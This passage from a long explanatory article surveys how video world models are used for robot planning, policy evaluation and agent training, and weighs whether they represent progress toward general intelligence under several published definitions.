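| Sora 2 Pro | 0.255 | 0.362 |
| Vidar | 0.054 | 0.206 |

Wan 2.6 has the best average score on RBench but ranks fifth on long-horizon planning. Several RBench researchers work at ByteDance, which makes Seedance, but RBench's ranking of ten models agreed closely with the preferences of 30 people.

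No robot acted on any of these videos. If a generated gripper closes a centimetre to the side of a cup and the cup rises anyway, a judge may not notice, but a robot copying the movement would fail to lift the cup. Conversely, Vidar scored low, which Deng and colleagues attribute to a lack of general knowledge about the world, but it might still be useful on the particular robots it was adapted to, and RBench doesn't test that.

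*WorldArena* (2026) gives a more favourable impression of specialised models. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores, but the paper's examples suggest that models with good-looking video tend to drift away from the task, while models made for robots produce more coherent actions.

### Working out the actions from a video

One way to test a generated plan is to have a robot follow it:

1. The video model receives the current camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and generates a video of the robot doing it.
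2. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, compares neighbouring frames $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$ and estimates the action that would lead from one to the other, $a_t = f(o_t, o_{t+1})$.
3. The robot carries out the estimated actions.
4. In a closed-loop system, the robot soon takes a new camera image and the process starts again. In an open-loop system, it carries out the whole plan without checking.

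*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design with a system called UniPi. To save computation, UniPi ran its plans open loop, meaning it didn't check the scene as it acted. Newer systems do check, and they start from much larger video models. VERA, from MIT, uses the same 14-billion-parameter video model to plan for a robot arm and for a many-jointed hand that turns a cube, but each robot needs its own inverse dynamics model.

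Some systems skip the inverse dynamics model. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes methods that track an object through the generated video and move the robot's gripper along the same path. This assumes that the object doesn't shift in the gripper.

An experiment in *OpenWAM* shows more clearly what the video model contributes. The researchers adapted only the video predictor to four new simulated tasks and left the inverse dynamics model unchanged, so anything the system learned about those tasks must have come through the video predictor. The robot succeeded 94.0% of the time, about as often as policies tuned on each task (93.0%).

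That result depended on an inverse dynamics model that used only a short stretch of video and was trained on movements outside the usual demonstrations. One that used the full context succeeded only 47.0% of the time, perhaps because it had learned to repeat familiar sequences of actions instead of following the video. The video predictor also needed robot footage. On LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated tasks, training on robot video and adapting the model to work in time order raised success from 68.4% to 97.8%.

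### Imagining several actions and choosing one

A video model can also predict the result of each action a robot might take. In Video Language Planning, another 2023 system from Du and colleagues, a vision-language model proposed steps in words and a video model generated video of the result of each one. The vision-language model then estimated which result was closest to the goal, and the system searched through many such sequences to build a long plan.

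Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, turned this approach into a closed-loop benchmark that works with many video models:

1. A policy, often a vision-language model, proposes $M$ sequences of actions.
2. The video model generates what the robot would see after each sequence.
3. A scoring program compares the results and picks the best.
4. The robot carries out all or part of the chosen sequence, observes what actually happened and starts again.

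If $A_m$ is a proposed sequence, $O_m$ the video generated for it, $o$ the current view and $g$ the goal, the choice is

$$m^* = \arg\max_m\, S(A_m, O_m \mid o, g)$$

The tests run in conventional simulators, which determine what actually happens when the agent acts. In active recognition, the agent moves around to identify a partly hidden object. In image navigation, it must reach the place where a given picture was taken. The table shows results for the same vision-language policy with and without the video model that helped it most in the main comparison.

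| Task | Episodes | No video model | Best video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active recognition | 551 | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Image navigation | 144 | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Robot manipulation | 200 | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The gain in manipulation is four episodes, and picking the best of several video models tends to exaggerate gains, so the improvement could easily be chance. Moving a camera through a room mostly requires predicting how stationary things will look from a new position, whereas picking something up requires predicting contact, friction and how the object will move.

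Manipulation improved much more when the proposals came from a 3D diffusion policy, a controller without a language model. Its success rate rose from 24.0% to 44.7% with an adapted video model. Some of that gain may come from the scoring program, which the policy didn't have when it worked alone.

Success also depends heavily on the policy that proposes actions. In image navigation, a rule-based policy succeeded 2.1% of the time alone and 22.9% of the time with the adapted video model Wan 2.1. A vision-language model used in place of the rules succeeded 35.4% of the time without any generated video, so it contributed more on this task than the video model did.

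### Does better-looking video help?

Picture quality did not reliably predict success in World-in-World. Stable Video Diffusion, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 57.7% in active recognition, the same as HunyuanVideo, which has 13 billion. Further training on pairs of actions and resulting views raised Stable Video Diffusion's score to 61.0%. The much larger Wan 2.2 scored 59.5% without that training.

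Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than appearance. They measured controllability by comparing each predicted view with what the agent actually saw after the same actions, so their measure also reflects whether the prediction was right. Active recognition was an exception, with the best score (64.8%) coming from Runway's Gen-4, a commercial clip generator controlled only by text. In that task, the generated views also helped the agent name the object, so better pictures may have helped with recognition as well as with choosing a route.

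Using more imagined futures helped too. When Stable Video Diffusion ran an average of 11 times per episode instead of 3, success in active recognition rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. Longer imagined futures were less reliable because the video models could simulate short changes but struggled to keep track of a scene over many steps.

More footage may not fix the difficulty with objects. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained models on a huge collection of first-person video and measured their predictions of people's hands separately from their predictions of what the hands did to objects. The hand predictions came close to the limit of the measure, but the object predictions were much worse. In one example, the hands are almost exactly in the right place, but the paper they are folding has the wrong shape throughout. A planner that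 chooses between actions by comparing their imagined results would be relying on incorrect predictions of the folded paper.

Like CollabVR, *WorldGuide* (2026) chooses each step based on the generated result of the previous one. This raised task success to 33.3%, from 11.7% when the whole sequence was fixed in advance. But those scores, like ViDecide's for moving blocks, measure success in generated videos. If WorldGuide wrongly shows a knot coming undone, it chooses the next step as if the knot were untied.

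### Planning without drawing the result

Meta's V-JEPA 2 makes the same kind of choice without generating pixels. An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, $z$, and a picture of the goal into another list, $z_g$. A predictor $P$ estimates how the first list would change after a sequence of actions $a$, and the planner looks for the actions that minimise

$$\| P(z, a) - z_g \|$$

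In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and an action predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They then tested the system on robot arms in laboratories that had contributed none of the recordings. The robot carried out the first action of each plan, took a new picture and planned again.

In one laboratory, V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 8 of 10 trials. Cosmos, a video generation model used with the same kind of planner, failed all 10. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each action, while Cosmos took about 4 minutes even though it evaluated far fewer candidate actions. With only 10 trials per model, the success rates are very uncertain, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

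Meta ran the comparison, which covers one early version of Cosmos. The researchers also supplied intermediate goal pictures, such as one of the gripper holding the cup, so V-JEPA 2 planned a short movement towards each picture and didn't have to work out the order of the steps.

Scores for this kind of planning can also depend heavily on how the test sets the goal. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* describes an independent check of LeWorldModel, another model that predicts without generating pixels. Two test procedures published with the model gave success rates of 14% and 84% for the same trained network. Changing only how the test constructed the goal cut the rate to 8%.

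### Turning a video generator into a controller

A world-action model combines video prediction and control in one network. Given the current view $o$ and an instruction $c$, it learns which future frames $o'$ and actions $a$ go together:

$$p(o', a \mid o, c) = p(o' \mid o, c)\; p(a \mid o, o', c)$$

The first factor on the right is video prediction and the second is inverse dynamics, so a single model performs both of UniPi's steps. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), the DreamZero paper, describes video prediction as an implicit visual planner that guides the actions. The main alternative is a vision-language-action model, which starts from a vision-language model and learns to output actions.

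Dyna Robotics' Dyna-2, released in August 2026, is the largest published test of whether training on video of people helps robots. Dyna trained versions of it on 1,000 to 1 million hours of first-person human video and no robot footage. It then gave each version up to 10 hours of robot data per task and tested it on 14 tasks with physical robots. The results below come from a gmagazine summary of Dyna's technical report.

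| Hours of human video | Average score, 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox | Untwisting a bottle cap | Fetching a drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% | 40% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% | 50% | 83% |

The average kept rising, but most of the gain from the last tenfold increase came from one task. If all 14 tasks count equally, the lockbox accounts for about 6 of the 8 points gained, and the other 13 tasks improved by only about 2 points on average.

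Dyna's model also learned from approximate action labels, which the company derived by tracking people's hands in 3D and using their wrist positions and grasps. To isolate the effect of video, the company kept the labelled footage at 50,000 hours and added another 50,000 hours without labels. The error in predicting the actions of robots the model had never seen fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human actions rose slightly. The unlabelled video therefore seems to have helped the model transfer from human hands to robot arms. Success on physical tasks could improve by much less than prediction error, though.

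According to gmagazine's summary, Dyna-2 predicted video during training but neither generates nor uses future video when it controls a robot. Instead, it maps current and past observations directly to actions. Its successes therefore can't show that a robot can follow a generated plan, even though Dyna Robotics (2026) quotes co-founder Jason Ma describing the model as one that "imagines how the physical world moves before taking action".

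Dyna also compared Dyna-2 with Dyna-1, its earlier vision-language-action model, at a customer site that was new to both models. Dyna-2's work met the customer's quality standard 87% of the time, against 46% for Dyna-1. Dyna Robotics reported in a corrected release that both models had a 99.9% task success rate in its real-world evaluations, so Dyna-2's advantage there was in the quality of its work. Topic Queue points out that Dyna designed, ran and scored its own benchmarks, chose the evaluators for the comparison with Dyna-1 and released no weights.

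Runway has released the weights of its world-action model, Praxis-1, which makes it easier for others to test. The model predicts actions from camera images, the robot's state and a task, and it needs fine-tuning for each new kind of robot. Runway's product page gives no success rates.

World-action models showed no clear advantage in RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from Nvidia that tests many policies on the same tasks. On one group of tasks, the world-action model DreamZero succeeded in 140 of 420 attempts and the vision-language-action model π0.5 in 142. DreamZero succeeded in 147 of 840 attempts on a second group and 58 of 220 on a third, compared with 200 and 48 for π0.5. Only π0.5's lead on the second group looks too large to be chance. The two models differ in much more than their starting point, so these results don't isolate the effect of video training.

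General language models have also become surprisingly good at controlling robots. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. It sets gripper positions directly, but its reasoning pauses last for seconds, which is too slow for most robot work. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did very well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging digits into the largest number, but did poorly on tasks that need precise movements. A high average score on robot tasks can therefore reflect general knowledge as much as an understanding of motion.

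### Testing a robot inside generated video

Robot trials are slow and can break things, so developers would like to run some of them in generated video. Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *WorldGym*, describe the basic procedure:

1. The test starts from an image of a scene, and the policy chooses an action.
2. The video model generates what the robot's camera would show after that action.
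3. The policy treats the generated frames as real and chooses its next action, and so on until the attempt ends.
4. A vision-language model judges whether the robot succeeded. Repeating the test many times gives an estimated success rate.

The policy does all the planning here, as SIMA does in Genie 3's worlds, but the video model has to respond correctly to bad actions as well as good ones.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared tests in a Veo-based simulator with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulator predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects or backgrounds. This helps in choosing between policies, but a simulator can rank them correctly and still be wrong about how often each one succeeds.

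*DreamDojo* (2026) presents an Nvidia model trained on 44,000 hours of first-person human video. Because that footage has no robot commands, the model learns to infer "latent actions", compact descriptions of what changed between frames. It then trains on data from a specific robot to connect these to real motor commands. According to *Paper Notes* on DreamDojo (2026), success rates inside the model had a correlation of 0.995 with real ones across six versions of a policy. A correlation from six points is easily inflated if some versions are much better than others, and it can be high even if the simulated rates are too high.

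*ProWorld* (2026) reports both the correlation and the size of the bias. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, its correlation with real success was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World. If $x$ is the real success rate in per cent and $y$ the generated one, the best-fitting line is

$$y = 0.82x + 10.53$$

On this line, a policy that always fails in reality would appear to succeed about 11% of the time. The figure was about 18% before the developers added recordings of failed attempts to the training data, although the correlation was already 0.93. A video model trained mostly on successful attempts probably tends to show the robot completing a grasp that should have missed.

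Tests in generated video could give the correct success rate for a policy but show it failing for the wrong reasons. *WorldFailBench* (2026) runs the same policy from the same starting conditions in generated video and in a simulator or on a physical robot, then compares the type of failure and the stage at which it occurs. If the real robot drops cups but the generated one can't find them, a developer relying on the video could fix the wrong fault.

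### Practising in a generated world

An agent can also learn by trial and error inside a world model. The clearest demonstration is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play, then trained an agent inside it with reinforcement learning. The agent played the real game only when they tested it after training.

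Its hardest task was to get a diamond, which takes many steps, from collecting wood to making an iron pickaxe, and can require more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent rarely succeeded, getting a diamond in 0.7% of attempts, but it made an iron pickaxe in 29%, so skills practised in generated video did carry over to the actual game.

The world model could use only 9.6 seconds of earlier video, so it didn't have to remember a whole route to a diamond. During the final test, Minecraft stored the tunnels and the agent's inventory. The recordings came from the same game and included many examples of people making tools, so the result is little evidence of whether the method would transfer to a different game.

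Researchers are trying the same approach with physical robots. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) improve a robot policy through reinforcement learning in a generated world, then test it on real tasks such as sorting moving bricks and packing a backpack. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues report a video model that stays stable for 10 minutes and can generate training data for policies. Both start with data from robots, which ties the generated world to the robot that will later act in the real one.

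Google DeepMind has used Genie 3 in a broader but less closely measured way. Its SIMA 2 agent, introduced in November 2025, uses a Gemini model to interpret instructions and choose actions. In worlds that Genie 3 had just generated, SIMA 2 could orient itself and take sensible actions towards a goal, such as walking to a named object. It could also practise there, with Gemini setting tasks and estimating how well it did. The tasks had to be short because Genie 3 keeps a scene consistent only briefly. They also took place only in generated worlds, so they don't show that anything SIMA 2 learned there would help it in an ordinary game or on a robot.

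In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a version of Genie 3 adapted to generate both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. Engineers can use it to see how the driving software would respond to events too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a tornado near the road. The announcement mainly showed example scenes. Waymo could test whether the simulator correctly predicts the software's behaviour by replaying ordinary drives in it and comparing the results with what the cars did, but it has very few recordings of tornadoes to check against.

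## Do these abilities count as progress towards general intelligence?

Better memory and planning in video models would be modest progress under most definitions of general intelligence, because those definitions also require many abilities that have little to do with video. The case for video models is stronger when they are part of a larger system, where they could help a robot predict the physical results of its actions or give other AI systems a simulated environment to practise in. Much of the disagreement about video models arises because people are arguing about different claims.

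### Three definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests, and gives each one 10% of a total score. The paper scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The table shows the parts of the test closest to what video models do, along with long-term memory.

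| Ability | Points available | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Generating images and short videos | 3 | 2 |
| Visual reasoning, such as mentally folding a shape | 2 | 0 |
| Spatial scanning, such as finding a path through a maze | 1 | 0 |
| Visual working memory | 4 | 1 |
| Planning | 1 | 1 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 |

A video model with full marks in the first five rows would score 11%. Even that is generous, since the example of planning is a 14-day trip to three cities with limited flights, and video is an awkward format for an itinerary. Long-term memory storage means keeping new information from one day to the next. One task is to recreate a layout that the user went over with the system the day before. Video models that retrieve old frames do so within a session, and retrieving them doesn't change the models' weights. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows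 in language models as a workaround for missing long-term memory, and stored frames seem to be a similar one.

The total may understate what a video model could add to another system. GPT-5 was missing 43 points, 7 of them in the four visual abilities in the table. But language models have improved since then, so this gap may now be smaller. Given a picture and the rules, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote out correct moves for nearly all of ViDecide's FlowFree and Sokoban puzzles.

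The equal weights are also debatable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with no long-term memory could still score 9 points for speed, and asks whether anyone should call it generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can hide a crippling weakness, and recommend reporting all ten scores. For a video model, those ten scores would be more informative than the 11% total, because all of its points come from three of the ten areas.

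*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and past experience into new skills over some range of tasks, rather than how much skill it has. With enough training data, developers can train a system to almost any level of skill at a known task, so a high score on that task reveals little about the system's intelligence. By this standard, much of ViDecide's success on its training puzzles reflects the data it was trained on, and its weak results on new layouts are more informative.

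A video model would do well under Chollet's definition if it could learn an unfamiliar kind of puzzle from a few examples. His ARC-AGI benchmark tests this with tasks that show pairs of pictures, before and after an unstated change. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new picture. *From Generation to Generalization* (2025) turned these tasks into videos that show the first picture for half the clip and then switch to the second. After fine-tuning in this format, the open model CogVideoX1.5 solved some tasks, although its original training had included nothing like them. Its results were far below the best at the time.

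*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025) found that video models learned from less data than language models on ARC-AGI and several other visual tasks, including route planning and cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to fixed rules). This is good evidence that video is better preparation than text for learning visual puzzles. It is weaker evidence of general learning efficiency, because Chollet's measure also counts a system's prior experience, and video models have trained on an enormous amount of footage.

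Chollet also proposes that a fair test should assume only the knowledge people seem to be born with. That includes expecting objects not to vanish, appear from nowhere or pass through each other. Video models often break these rules, so they start at a disadvantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sets out the common objection that his approach ties general intelligence too closely to one class of abstract puzzle. A model could become very good at ARC-AGI and remain poor at most other tasks.

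*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates AI systems separately on how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "expert" system at least the 90th. The paper classes the image generators DALL-E 2 and Imagen as expert but narrow, and a video generator that only makes clips presumably belongs with them. Better clips would raise its performance level without making it more general. To count as general, it would have to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

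Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. By that standard, if a video model reliably solved unfamiliar planning problems, the result would count even if the model was only generating pictures.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare systems with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties. They note that thoughts may take the form of images, so a model that generated a video of a possible move and used it to choose the next one could get credit for thinking. But they also separate the ability to produce an output from the ability to decide what to produce. A video model that faithfully draws a language model's plan shows only the ability to produce an output.

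Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing whole systems, including their built-in tools. CollabVR, in which Gemini plans and a video model generates each step, would then get a single score. To measure the video model's contribution, a tester would have to replace or remove it and see how much the score fell. The researchers recognise a related difficulty, that a person doesn't obviously become more intelligent when handed a calculator.

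### Does good prediction require a model of the world?

The best-known argument for the relevance of video models has four parts:

1. To predict video accurately, a network has to keep track of objects, physical laws and the effects of actions.
2. With enough data and computation, training makes a network predict better, and therefore keep better track of these things.
3. An intelligent agent needs the same knowledge to foresee the results of what it does.
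4. So larger and better video models are progress towards general intelligence.

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) made most of this case when Sora was introduced. OpenAI reported that Sora often kept people and objects consistent after they left the frame, that a painter's brushstrokes could stay on the canvas, and that the model could generate Minecraft footage while also controlling the player. OpenAI attributed these abilities to scale because the model had no built-in rules about 3D space or objects. It concluded that further scaling was a promising path to simulators of the physical world. On Sora's product page, OpenAI called the ability to understand and simulate the real world "an important milestone for achieving AGI".

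The evidence in that report was a set of sample videos without success rates. OpenAI also listed failures, such as glass that didn't shatter properly, food that stayed whole after someone bit it and objects that appeared from nowhere. Later tests found similar problems in much newer models.

The argument depends most on the claim that better prediction brings better tracking. In the Rubik's Cube study, a larger model had a lower prediction error than a smaller one but got far fewer stickers right, so a model can predict better and still track worse. The first claim also covers only accurate prediction, and a video can look plausible without being accurate. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes one in which a dog loses its collar behind a love seat.

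Some causes never appear on camera. An overview of world models in Mint gives the example of a broken freezer at the back of a shop, which makes the fish go bad. A model trained on long enough footage may in principle have to learn about freezers, because the spoiled fish will eventually appear. But probably few recordings follow one shop from the breakdown to the spoiled fish, while people who write about spoiled fish usually mention the cause.

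### Could video follow the path of language models?

Language models trained to predict text can also translate, write code and solve problems that nobody specifically trained them for. Learning to predict video may lead to similarly general abilities in vision. OpenAI drew this comparison in its Sora report, and in 2025 it suggested that Sora 2 might be the "GPT-3.5 moment for video", according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. The main evidence for this possibility is the range of visual tasks that Veo 3 could attempt from a prompt alone.

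Vincent Sitzmann, who works on visual scene models at MIT, expects a similar moment for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, he describes a goal that is decades away: a trained AI that could be loaded onto an unfamiliar robot and learn on its own how the robot's body and surroundings work. Such an AI would nearly meet Chollet's definition, at least for physical skills.

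One weakness in the comparison with language models is the training data. People write down their reasoning, along with instructions, proofs and computer programs, so a model that learns to predict text gets practice at all of these. A video of a chess game shows the moves but usually not why the players chose them. Text can also serve directly as an action. A computer can run code as soon as a language model writes it, but a robot needs a further step to work out its movements from a video.

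Wiedemer and colleagues use the analogy to suggest only that video models could become general-purpose models for vision, replacing separate programs for jobs such as finding edges or picking out objects. That could happen without bringing general intelligence much closer, since Hendrycks and colleagues give all of visual processing only 10% of their score.

### Does general intelligence need physical foresight?

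Robots have to predict what will happen when they push, lift or drop something, and video is the most plentiful record of such events. Runway has made this case for several years. In *Introducing General World Models* (2023), it called its video generator Gen-2 a very early and limited form of general world model, still lacking features such as consistent maps of an environment, the ability to move and interact within it, and realistic models of how people behave. Runway now sells world simulation and robotics tools alongside its creative products, so it evidently still believes in the approach and has a commercial interest in it.

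Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has presented the Veo video model as a step towards world models, according to The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model*. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both expect a world model to emerge inside a neural network if it trains on enough video, 3D simulations and other data beyond text.

Robot experiments give this argument some support, mostly for navigation and for choosing between control programs, and less for handling objects. But the argument is about robots, and none of the three definitions above requires one. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills, and Morris and colleagues say that physical abilities would make a system more general but aren't a prerequisite for AGI.

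A supporter who wants to connect robots to general intelligence also has to claim that some kinds of thinking can only develop through experience of the physical world. Morris and colleagues consider this possible. The success of language models at mathematics and programming suggests that much thinking can develop without such experience, but it doesn't show whether all of it can.

### Is video the wrong thing to predict?

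Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, agrees that intelligent agents need world models but doubts that these models should predict pixels. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese digest of an English article on the subject, summarises his reasoning. A person who imagines a glass falling off a table expects it to break, but doesn't work out where every splinter and drop of water will land. LeCun therefore wants models that predict a compressed description of what happens and leave out details that don't matter for a decision. V-JEPA 2 is the most complete public example of such a model.

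The tiny network that tracked a Rubik's Cube without drawing it supports part of this view, but its designers had already specified that colours were what mattered. A general system would have to discover what matters for itself. According to 蒋, Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on these models, considers that the biggest open question. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a compressed description has kept the right information. V-JEPA 2 has also not been shown to produce descriptions rich enough for planning in an open-ended environment.

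Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project, gives another reply. Dreamer 4 learns by trying to reproduce pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space, so pixels can provide the training signal even if the agent doesn't reason in pixels. Hafner also questions whether it is wise to discard so much detail, since what seems irrelevant in one task may matter in another. Most video generators also work on compressed latents, but developers design that compression to rebuild the picture, so it must keep visual details whether or not they help with decisions.

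LeCun's other objection is that a system can picture an event without being able to control it. A video generator estimates which videos are likely given a prompt. To plan, an agent has to predict how different actions would change the outcome. A convincing video of a car rounding a bend doesn't specify how far to turn the steering wheel, and it may show the car moving at a speed that would send a real one off the road. In Mint, LeCun describes his goal as a system that uses its world model to find the best sequence of actions for a task.

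This objection is strong against clip generators but weaker against video world models, which take actions as input. Inverse dynamics models can also be used to recover actions from a generated video. The predicted results may still be wrong, especially for actions that fail, which are rarer in ordinary footage than successful ones.

Both sides have money at stake. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models, and Hafner worked on Dreamer 4 at Google DeepMind, which also makes Veo and Genie.

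### Who gets to use the name "world model"?

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWorldLib*, try to settle the matter with a definition. For them, a world model is a model or framework that is centred on perception, can interact and has long-term memory, and that uses these to understand and predict a complex world. They start from three standard probability distributions:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad p(o_t \mid s_t), \qquad p(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

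Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, including whatever the model remembers, and $a_t$ is an action. The left-hand expression describes how the action changes the state, the middle one describes what the model would observe, $o_t$, and the right-hand one gives the reward, $r_t$, a number for how good the result is. A text-to-video model has a prompt instead. It receives no observations of its surroundings, and nobody can act on the scene while the model runs.

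Zeng and colleagues exclude text-to-video generation from the core tasks of world models, though they accept that it shows some understanding of physics. They include interactive video generation, in which the next frames depend on a user's or agent's actions. Several of them work on the Kling team at Kuaishou, which sells a leading video generator, so the exclusion doesn't obviously serve their employer.

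The definition is useful for sorting systems by what they do, but less useful for judging what a network has learned, because the same network can meet the definition or fall short of it depending on how it is set up. Runway's clip generator Gen-4.5 already contained knowledge before the company turned it into the interactive GWM-1, even if the further training improved that knowledge. Many clip generators also take some visual input, in the form of pictures or earlier footage. An interactive model that forgets a room after three turns of the camera meets the requirement for long-term memory only loosely.

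A system can also be relevant to general intelligence without being a world model in this sense. Zeng and colleagues exclude code generation and web search too, because these don't usually involve the physical world, but a system that can write software and research unfamiliar questions covers more of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities than any video model does.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI systems lack, 蒋 reports. Researchers haven't agreed on what such a model should represent, and it isn't clear that an internal picture of physical reality would produce intelligence that generalises. Mitchell expects world models to bring real improvements, but she worries that companies will use the term to cover every remaining gap between current AI and AGI.

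One gap she mentions is metacognition, or knowing how much one knows. A video model's wrong answers normally look as polished as its right ones. Developers could generate many videos for the same problem and treat differing answers as a sign of doubt, but this fails when a model is consistently wrong, as Veo 3 was on reflections and rotations.

Hafner is much more optimistic. He argues that a system able to represent the rules by which the world works would already be very close to AGI, because understanding is the core of intelligence. But he says current systems lack temporal abstraction, the ability to think about what will happen over a long period without simulating every moment. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks that making the models larger probably won't be enough. In his view, people switch between many different models of the world depending on the task, and some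 of these models represent causes or other people's thoughts.

### Four claims that people run together

Calling video models "a step towards AGI" could mean several things. The table lists four positions on what the models could contribute and what would have to be true for each to hold.

| Position on video models | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| A route to general AI | Improving video prediction eventually produces most of the other abilities as well |
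| A component of general AI | A larger system does better with a video model than with a cheaper substitute |
| A source of training worlds | Skills that an agent learns in generated scenes carry over to other settings |
| None of these | Other methods provide the same benefits more cheaply or reliably |

Few researchers defend the first position without qualification. OpenAI's Sora report came close, but it promised simulators of the world and did not explain how a simulator would become generally intelligent. Hassabis's description of Veo as a step towards world models is as consistent with video models being a component of general intelligence as with their being a route to it. LeCun considers a world model one essential part of an intelligent system, but he favours a different kind of model from video generators.

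A video model could be a useful component of an intelligent system without being intelligent itself. If using generated videos of several possible futures helps a robot navigate, the video model has been useful even if another program proposed the actions and chose between them. Its usefulness should be compared with that of the alternatives, such as an abstract predictor like V-JEPA 2, a conventional physics simulator or a language model's written prediction. Any of these might be good enough for a planner and need less computation.

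Simulating a world for training agents requires even less of the video model. A flight simulator helps to train pilots but can't plan a flight. Google presents Genie partly as a training world of this kind. Mint gives the example of a robot shopkeeper that would need billions of hours of practice, which would be far easier to collect in simulation than in real shops. The simulated shop has to respond correctly to the robot's mistakes, but it doesn't need goals or plans. If an agent learned to run a real shop this way, most of the credit for intelligence would belong to the agent rather than the video model.

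An alternative for this job is a system that builds an explicit 3D scene. Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, creates the whole space at the start, so the next aisle exists before anyone walks into it and several users can share the same scene. Those are advantages over a video model that generates each view on demand, but a fixed scene still needs some way to represent change.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supports the idea that video models may be unnecessary. In 2023 he said that a large language model learns a world model in training, because learning the principles behind so much text is the only way to compress it. Mint describes an experiment from the same year that supports his claim. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Inside the network they found a record of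 which pieces were where, and when they altered the record, the model's later behaviour changed to match.

By contrast, 蒋 describes a 2024 study in which a language model learned from directions for New York taxi journeys. It could give sensible routes between two places but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had learned many routes without learning an accurate map. The results resemble those for video models. Prediction can produce an internal model of a situation, but good outputs in ordinary cases don't prove that it has.

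### What the closure of Sora shows

Commercial success is separate from all four positions. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A video model could likewise transform advertising or film-making and still be a narrow tool, while a model that helped robots plan might never make an attractive film.

People have drawn opposing conclusions about video and AGI from OpenAI's decision in 2026 to close Sora. Axios reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and was short of computing power, which Sora used heavily. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day and that its daily users had fallen by more than half from a peak of about a million. By then, Sora 2 Pro was 19th on a leading text-to-video ranking. OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's computing resources to a new model for coding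 and business products and turned down the team's proposal to train another video model for ChatGPT.

These are reasons to close an expensive product that was losing to its rivals. They don't show that OpenAI had found a technical limit to what video models can learn, and continued investment by ByteDance and Kuaishou doesn't rule one out.

The decision is some evidence of OpenAI's priorities. A company that believed larger video generators were the main route to general intelligence would be unlikely to stop training them to save computing power for coding products. However, OpenAI told Axios that Sora's research team would continue to work on world simulation for robotics, which is consistent with seeing video models as a component of general intelligence or a source of training worlds. The statement is fairly weak evidence of that view, because it came from a spokesperson announcing a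 closure, and reassigning a team costs much less than training and running a new model.

### Hours of software work and seconds of video

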